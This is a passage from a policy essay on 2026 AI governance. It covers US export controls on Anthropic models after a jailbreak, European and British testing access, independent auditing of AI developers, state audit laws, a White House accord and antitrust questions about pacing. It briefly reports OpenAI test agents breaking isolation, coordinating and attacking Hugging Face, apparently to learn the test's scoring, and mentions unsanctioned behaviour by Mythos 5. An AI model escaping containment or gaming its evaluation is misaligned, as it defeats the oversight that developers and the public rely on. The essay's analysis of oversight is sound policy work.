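Another dispute is over how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It considered Amazon's finding narrow, and argued that nobody can currently make a model that resists every narrow jailbreak. A government that recalled models on this basis would therefore have to recall all of them. The argument is persuasive for trivial faults, but the company selling the model should not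 make the final decision about which faults are trivial.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could still be fast. For example, Congress could allow a 14-day emergency suspension, require officials to publish their reasons once the developer had fixed the fault, and give the developer a hearing before any extension.

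A statute could also target the danger more accurately than the directive, under which an American criminal could lawfully have kept access to Fable 5 but a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software could not.

Some critics suspected favouritism. R Street, a free-market think tank, noted that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many other companies' models too. Nobody has shown that the directive was a punishment, but the government could not easily show otherwise because it published no reasons for the directive.

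R Street also says the directive amounts to the compulsory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. The order said only that its own provisions did not authorise licensing, so Commerce could still use older laws, but the difference is small for developers. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the new reviews are when a company that had cooperated with the government still faced export controls.

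### Who got access back first

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick said he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and that these organisations no longer needed a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

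On the same day, another AI developer announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. The government was therefore influencing who got early access at two companies, less than a month after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing system.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though no American law requires approval to release an AI model.

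By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government more early access to powerful models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power.

Anthropic also proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. An agreed scale would have given both sides a better way to argue about the Amazon report, which on Anthropic's evidence would have scored low on added capability. But Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it announced no role for people outside the industry in setting the thresholds.

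Foreign partners had to keep waiting for Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for other partners at home and abroad. This arrangement was arguably worse for accountability than the directive itself, because a foreign power company without access could not tell whether Anthropic or the government was refusing it, and so did not know whom to persuade.

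### Europe's negotiations

The European Union had sought access to Mythos since the spring. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only organisation outside the United States among the roughly 40 that first received the model. After weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco in late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. Some reports in June that ENISA already had access were therefore premature.

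The terms took much longer to settle. One open question in June was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes months of difficult negotiation over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and says the American export controls made the talks harder.

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the model to its first partners 93 days earlier, and had launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days before the announcement. ENISA did not receive the newer version. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

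The export controls lasted only 18 days, so they cannot explain the whole delay. Anthropic may have been slow, the Commission may have held out for better terms, or American officials may have continued to object after June. Unlike people in most countries, Europeans had public officials negotiating for them, but those officials were asking a favour of a foreign company that their voters could not hold responsible for its answer.

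### Britain's testers lose early access

Britain had better access than the EU until September. Press accounts of when Britain had access are unreliable, partly because Anthropic gave several models similar names. For example, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that AISI received Mythos 5 when it launched in April, but the model launched that month was Mythos Preview. The dates are more reliable in Anthropic's own statements, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

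| Date in 2026 | AISI's access | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Tested Mythos Preview | Shah |
| By 13 May | Tested a newer version of Mythos Preview | Shah |
| Weeks before 9 June | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release | Anthropic |
| July | Tested Mythos 5 | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| 1 September | Reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch | ITPro |

According to ITPro, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI, although similar American organisations received it. This was apparently the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. British officials reportedly worried about a wider protectionist trend among American technology companies. However, AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so any such trend was not universal.

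Anthropic had not publicly explained the exclusion when ITPro published its article. American officials might have discouraged the company from sharing the model, or Anthropic might have thought that an updated version did not need another British test. In June Anthropic had criticised the US government for acting without a transparent process. A government that can threaten criminal penalties should meet a higher standard than a company that declines to share its product, but the exclusion still removed a public check, and Anthropic had not told the public why.

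### Testing by consent

AISI, a research organisation within a government ministry, could not insist on receiving the model, because no Act of Parliament gives it power to demand an unreleased model or to stop a release. It can test what companies choose to provide, study models that anyone can use, publish its findings and advise ministers. When ITPro asked about the exclusion, the government said that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and other companies, but did not claim that it had a right to the model.

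The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It too relies on voluntary agreements, as Hatheway explains, and cannot license models. By May it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the Secretary of Commerce can use export law against a company, as the events of June showed, while AISI has no comparable threat behind it. American developers therefore have a strong reason to keep CAISI satisfied.

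Testing by consent is still useful. Developers may tell a cooperative tester things they would not volunteer to a regulator, and AISI's results have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos. But a tester who publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model. ITPro mentions that AISI had published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. There is no evidence that the report led to AISI's exclusion, but testers who depend on a company's goodwill have reason to wonder whether it did.

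### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission is in a stronger legal position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, and require access to it for that purpose, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU;
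- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This procedure is much closer to the statutory process Anthropic said it wanted.

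Yet when ENISA finally received Mythos 5, five weeks after these powers took effect, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The AI Act would have been poorly suited to getting ENISA access, because it lets the Commission evaluate a model to check that its developer is following the law but does not entitle European agencies or hospitals to use the model to defend their networks.

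The Act's rules for developers also apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. If Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Europe, the Commission might have little to enforce. Although the Commission can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, it cannot make a foreign company sell a useful one there. Europeans would still be exposed to attacks that people elsewhere carried out with Mythos 5.1.

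### Did government involvement make access more legitimate?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers two tests that suit these events. The first is whether those in charge give reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. The second, which philosophers call non-domination, is whether those people can effectively challenge decisions that affect them. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and found these two conditions under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. Although the ratings are one person's judgments, the events in June fit the pattern. The government could stop Anthropic within hours, but it gave no proper justification and did not offer a hearing to the people it barred.

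| Step | Publicity | Reasons | Appeal | Voice of affected foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Text public, threshold classified | General aims only | No enforceable rights | None |
| Directive, 12 June | Letter not published | None in the letter | Licence application to Commerce, or a lawsuit | None |
| Partial approval, 26 June | Known through the press and Anthropic | "Appropriate safeguards" | No separate route | None |
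| Controls lifted, 30 June | Announced | Mostly given by Anthropic | No separate route for partners still waiting | None |
| ENISA's access, September | Outcome announced | None for withholding version 5.1 | None | The Commission negotiated |
| AISI's exclusion, September | Reported by the press | None | None | British officials could only object |
| Commission's powers since August | Set out in public law | Required when it requests access | EU courts | EU residents only, through their institutions |

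On this evidence, American intervention mostly shifted the decision from Anthropic to government officials, who also decided in private. It did show that the government could stop Anthropic, which matters a great deal for a dangerous technology, and the officials worked for an elected president. But they gave voters almost no reasons, and most of the people the directive barred could not vote in American elections.

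Some of these faults would be easy to fix. Commerce could have published a short summary of its concern once Anthropic had blocked the technique, and an official outside the department could have reviewed the order. Giving foreigners a voice would be harder. As a modest start, the United States could agree to let the public testing bodies of allied countries examine any model it reviews before release, and to give them written reasons when it refuses.

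## Independent auditors of AI companies

Government testers in Britain and the United States examine the models that companies agree to give them. Some researchers and legislators also want private third-party auditors to examine the companies themselves, much as financial auditors examine their accounts. The neutrality of such auditors depends largely on who selects and pays them, and at present AI developers usually do at least one of these.

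### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Under it, outsiders with secure access to confidential information would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal; theft of a model or of users' data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI.

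An audit is much broader than a model test, which might show whether a model will write a working exploit for a stranger. An audit would also examine how the company protects the model from theft, how its own staff use the model before release, and how managers make decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Six months after they published their paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Examining OpenAI's public products could not have shown whether the company was able to contain agents in a test.

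Auditors would need to examine the model's internals, how the company trained the model, how it allocates its computing power, and records of management decisions. They would also need to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool could summarise it for the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

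- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

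A label like this would be useful because customers might assume that an independent audit would have caught a developer's lie, when for now it might not have. Audit findings also go out of date when a company changes its model, so the paper proposes that they expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or for similar organisations. They know the work well, but their employers might gain if audits became compulsory.

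### Disputes about scope and access

Legislators have started to call these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs are licensed outside bodies that assess whether an AI developer or system meets stated safety criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that interest in IVOs has grown faster than knowledge of how to design them.

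They disagree with Brundage and colleagues about scope. They want each finding to apply only to one version of a system in one defined use, not to a developer or brand as a whole. They also think current plans focus too much on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. This is a fair criticism of AI policy as a whole, but the broader audit seems better for exceptionally dangerous technology, because a certificate for one use of a model does not show whether a thief could copy the model.

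Kalkar and colleagues are more helpful on what should happen when a company refuses to hand something over.

1. Before testing starts, the verifier writes a plan that states its question, its methods and the evidence it needs.
2. An oversight body decides whether the requests are proportionate.
3. If the company objects, it must propose an alternative. An arbitrator then makes a binding decision.
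4. If evidence is still missing, the verifier reports what it could not assess.

Without the fourth step, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the evidence for it. The problem already exists in government. When Michigan's state auditor examined an algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency, the agency, which depended on an outside supplier for the data, provided them late and incomplete.

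### Who chooses and who pays

A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. As a result, securities that depended on risky mortgages carried top ratings that investors relied on.

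One proposed solution is a compulsory fund that developers would pay into. An administrator independent of both developers and verifiers would select a verifier for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. A developer could object that a verifier was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they assessed. American drug companies already pay for scrutiny they do not control, through fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials.

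### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this would help comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a system in which the more polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards: auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

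It still worked badly, as *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, although a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or stopped auditing because they could not make a profit from accurate reports. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but 59% did.

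In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made three changes.

- **Assignment.** The researchers matched auditors to plants at random.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. In the second year the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.
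- **Back-checks.** Experts from other institutions repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. Auditors knew that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 6% |
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
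| Average organic pollution in waste water after the trial | about 300 mg per litre | about 150 mg per litre |
| Average particulates after the trial (limit 150) | over 250 | under 200 |

The auditors became much more honest, though too many readings still fell just below the limit. According to GlobalDev, a research blog, the same auditors could work in both groups, so the improvement probably came from their incentives rather than from the trial attracting more honest people. Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other plants.

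Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $580 per plant a year, $400 for doing the audits properly and $180 for the back-checks. They valued the pollution reduction at $7,275 per plant, but considered these estimates too rough to rule out that the reform had no net benefit. The trial also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

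### A market with few clients and few auditors

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence do not keep auditors honest if their clients can replace them. It is much weaker evidence of how much the trial's reform would improve AI audits, because the market for AI audits is so small.

Suppose that eight AI developers need an annual audit and four qualified firms have two clients each. A firm that lost one client would lose half of its audit income. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit lost about 7% of its audit income if it lost one plant. AI auditors would therefore have more reason to please their clients, which makes it more important to stop clients from choosing their own auditors.

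Unfortunately, the Gujarat reforms would also be harder to carry out.

- **Random assignment needs a choice of auditors.** In Gujarat more auditors applied than the trial could use. If two of the four AI firms had ties to a developer, the lottery would have only two names in it. Ties are likely, since Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share social networks, professional circles and views about risk with the developers' own staff.
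- **Back-checks need volume.** A 20% sample in Gujarat meant up to about 140 back-checks a year. Among eight AI audits it would mean one or two, so a second team would have to check some part of every audit.
- **Dismissal is costly.** If a regulator struck off one of four auditors, a quarter of the market's capacity would go with it, and the regulator might hesitate.

Accuracy is also harder to measure in AI audits. The back-checkers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest teams testing the same AI model may disagree because they used different methods, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of these methods have not yet been validated. Without an accepted way to measure accuracy, it would be hard to pay AI auditors for it.

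The benefits could also be smaller in AI, because the auditors in the trial were small private firms, and a well-known AI evaluator may be more like the large institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants. Duflo and colleagues think their reform would matter less for those institutions because they care more about their reputations.

For these reasons, the first step should probably be to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors directly. An independent fund could choose and pay them instead, even in a tiny market. Random selection could follow once there are enough auditors.

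### What California and Illinois now require

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. Newsom's office described them as the first such standards in the country, according to Ramos, a reporter. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO. The other bill, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters.

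SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different IVO the next year. California's other protections are technical expertise, conflict-of-interest policies, and the threat of losing the designation. Gujarat had similar rules for its auditors before the experiment.

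In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits of "large" frontier AI developers. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines "large" developers partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

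According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer hires a qualified auditor who has no financial interest in it. The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with its own published safety framework. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report are made public and sent to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Publication is an advance on the secret ratings of the nuclear utilities' institute. But under the Act, the developer still chooses the auditor, and the auditor measures the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The Act lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as the security of unreleased models, but a developer could still make compliance easier by promising less, as it could under the industry code that Hall proposes.

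The fines are also small. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, whereas the European Commission can fine companies up to 3%.

Two other states have taken smaller steps. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five IVOs and that Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

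### Outsiders inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 2028, American developers will admit outside auditors mainly by choice. In the spring of 2026, four companies simultaneously gave METR a month's access to unreleased models (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). But Kalkar and colleagues mention reports that developers have restricted what evaluators can see and given them extremely little time.

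On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a report on the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

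These findings embarrassed OpenAI and are far more informative than anything a test of its public products could have produced. They suggest that outside investigators can be frank about a developer that cooperates with them. However, METR described its investigation as brief, and it came after the attack. An audit of how OpenAI isolated its agents would have been more useful in June. Investigators with no legal right to a company's records also depend on what the company has kept and is willing to share.

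In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to build an evaluation practice. By mid-October there was a dispute over what evaluators could publish, which Kalkar and colleagues think threatens the evaluators' independence. On 15 October Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues consider vague.

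Embedding has a clear advantage over an annual visit because an evaluator who works in the building can see how staff use a model and ask about a problem on the day it appears. This is close to the access that Brundage and colleagues want. But the evaluator works among the people it is judging, and the company can withdraw its invitation. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, Accenture, which is the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

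The right to publish probably matters more than any other contract term. The inspectors at Peach Bottom kept their warnings secret, but a federal regulator could close the plant. Embedded evaluators who could not publish would also have to keep their warnings secret, with no such regulator to act. A reasonable contract would let them publish their conclusions within, say, 30 days. The company could remove dangerous technical details but could not change the conclusions, and the evaluators could say publicly if they had not seen enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

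### An independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI auditors first need something to audit against. He argues that the large developers already have serious internal procedures. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies cannot prove to outsiders that they followed their procedures.

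He wants an independent board to write a standard and a corps of auditors to check that each developer meets it. He does not want a federal agency to do this, because he says that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, who could dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will.

Accounting is the model for independent auditing of AI companies. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was what has been described as "a club". It changed because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would not recognise its rules unless it did. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee and became independent of the industry that funded it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms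 and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

An independent standard would fix the weakness in the Illinois law, which requires auditors to judge each developer by its own promises. The standard would also be hard for one government to use for partisan purposes. It might well be popular. Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development.

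But the accounting board relied heavily on governments. The club reformed because a public regulator could withhold something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because the law requires it. An AI board would need similar support. If Gadinis is right that federal agencies are too exposed to the president's influence, a state could provide it. For example, Illinois could amend its law so that auditors check compliance with the board's standard as well as with the developer's framework.

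Speed is also a problem, because the accountants took 28 years to get from a club to an independent board. They had centuries of bookkeeping to draw on, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. An AI board would have to base its first requirements on what auditors can already check, such as who has access to a model and whether the company investigated its last serious incident.

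It would also need members from outside both the industry and the small community of AI safety experts, because people who distrust an AI developer can still be harmed by a cyberattack that uses its AI, whereas investors who distrust a company's accounts can sell their shares. California's new working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may also consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but the law does not guarantee them a place.

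### Audits without the power to stop anything

Some critics fear that audits could make matters worse by reassuring people about a danger that remains. Kalkar and colleagues take their account of the credit ratings from an article by Keller Scholl, who warns in its title that independent AI audits may provide "a false sense of safety". If the top ratings before 2008 persuaded investors to buy securities they would otherwise have avoided, those ratings did more harm than having no ratings would have.

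Gujarat provides some evidence for this concern. In a separate part of their experiment, Duflo and colleagues increased government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations to those plants, but it did not significantly increase costly penalties, such as closing plants or cutting off their electricity. Pollution did not fall significantly either, though the best estimate was a reduction about half as large as the one from better audits. The inspections may therefore have helped a little, but finding more violations achieved less than one might hope when punishment remained unlikely.

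Better audits reduced pollution even though the auditors could not close a plant. The regulator could close plants, and accurate reports presumably made them take that threat more seriously. This supports the view of Kalkar and colleagues that an auditor should supply evidence and leave the decision to regulators, courts, insurers and customers. A private auditor that could halt a product would need more authority than a contract can give it, and developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

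Legislators therefore have to decide what an audit report will lead to. One danger is that it mainly protects the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. Victims would then have had to overcome a certificate from an organisation that the developer might have chosen. The enacted law is more cautious and makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

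A law could instead require a developer to stop all use of a model, inside and outside the company, if an auditor reports a serious fault. The developer could resume use once it had fixed the fault or won an appeal to a public body. Illinois relies on fines. A developer that expected to earn $200 million by releasing a model early, in breach of its own framework, would have little financial reason to wait if the maximum penalty were $3 million.

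## The White House accord and the rival bills in Congress

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, but at the start of December 2026 the United States had no such national law. Developers mainly followed promises they had made to each other and to the President, while members of Congress drafted competing bills on when the government could stop a dangerous model.

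### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research on testing. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and flaws in their models. For example, a member that found a way to trick its model into helping with a biological weapon could warn the others, whose models might have the same weakness.

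The Forum is a closed commercial consortium, since its members decide who may join. It has no equivalent of INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, and it cannot fine a member or hold back a member's model. Members still have good reason to exchange warnings, because a disaster at one developer would damage them all and sharing a warning takes little effort. Slowing down would be a much greater sacrifice, and the Forum cannot make members do it.

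The largest developers also talk to each other directly. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing a September 2026 Bloomberg report, says the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. The conservative Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the two-page text. Each company that signed made four commitments.

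1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) during training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
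4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and will make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

Under these commitments, the reports go to the company's own directors. The company does not have to send them to the government or publish them, whereas Illinois will require a public summary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Presumably, then, each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test.

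A company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly. Such promises might be enforceable through consumer protection law, as Hall suggests, but it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word.

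The accord has some value because its first commitment covers models in training as well as released products, and several of 2026's worst incidents happened during companies' own tests. A report to the board also makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody warned them. INPO similarly took its complaint about Peach Bottom to the board, but by then the federal regulator had closed the plant, and no regulator has a comparable role under the accord. A board committee may also have limited independence where one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, holds most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

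It is difficult to tell what the companies have done under the accord since September, because its four commitments have no deadlines and the reports they require are private. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture fits the third commitment, but it followed from a pledge Anthropic made before signing the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, and gave them 60 days to propose a definition.

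### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm warns that an agreement to slow down could violate the Sherman Act, because a court might see it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

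Suppose three developers would each have released a better model in January, but they agree to wait until July. For six months their customers have to use older models, and none of the three risks losing business to the other two. A customer could bring an antitrust suit even if the developers sincerely wanted more time for safety tests, and a customer who won could collect three times the damages. The antitrust objection is stronger here than it was against Project Glasswing, whose members may never have agreed to exclude anyone.

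Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about:

- loss of control over AI systems;
- cyber or biological threats;
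- attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Because Congress passes this bill every year, sponsors often add proposals that might not pass alone. Negotiators were still working on this year's bill in late November, so the exemption was not yet law. As reported, it would cover information sharing, but it would not clearly protect the three developers who agreed to wait until July.

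Many antitrust specialists think the companies do not need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former officials. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited worried developers to come in for a meeting. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. OpenAI agrees that it needs no waiver for its current safety talks with rivals.

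The companies' best argument is that the law is unclear about anything more ambitious. The 2014 statement concerns technical details such as the signatures of an attack, and does not settle whether rivals may discuss the pace of development or the timing of releases. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them. A friendly meeting with an official would neither stop a customer from suing nor bind the next administration. A developer that slows down alone may also lose business to a less careful one.

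The critics seem right that companies can share warnings under existing law, and a business review letter from the Justice Department could settle most remaining doubts. The companies are probably right that antitrust law obstructs a joint slowdown. But that may be a good thing, because an exemption would let a few firms decide when everyone else gets a better product, with no public body checking whether safety was the real reason.

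A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid the problem, since they would not need to agree on anything. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow the pace.

### Four proposals for stopping a model

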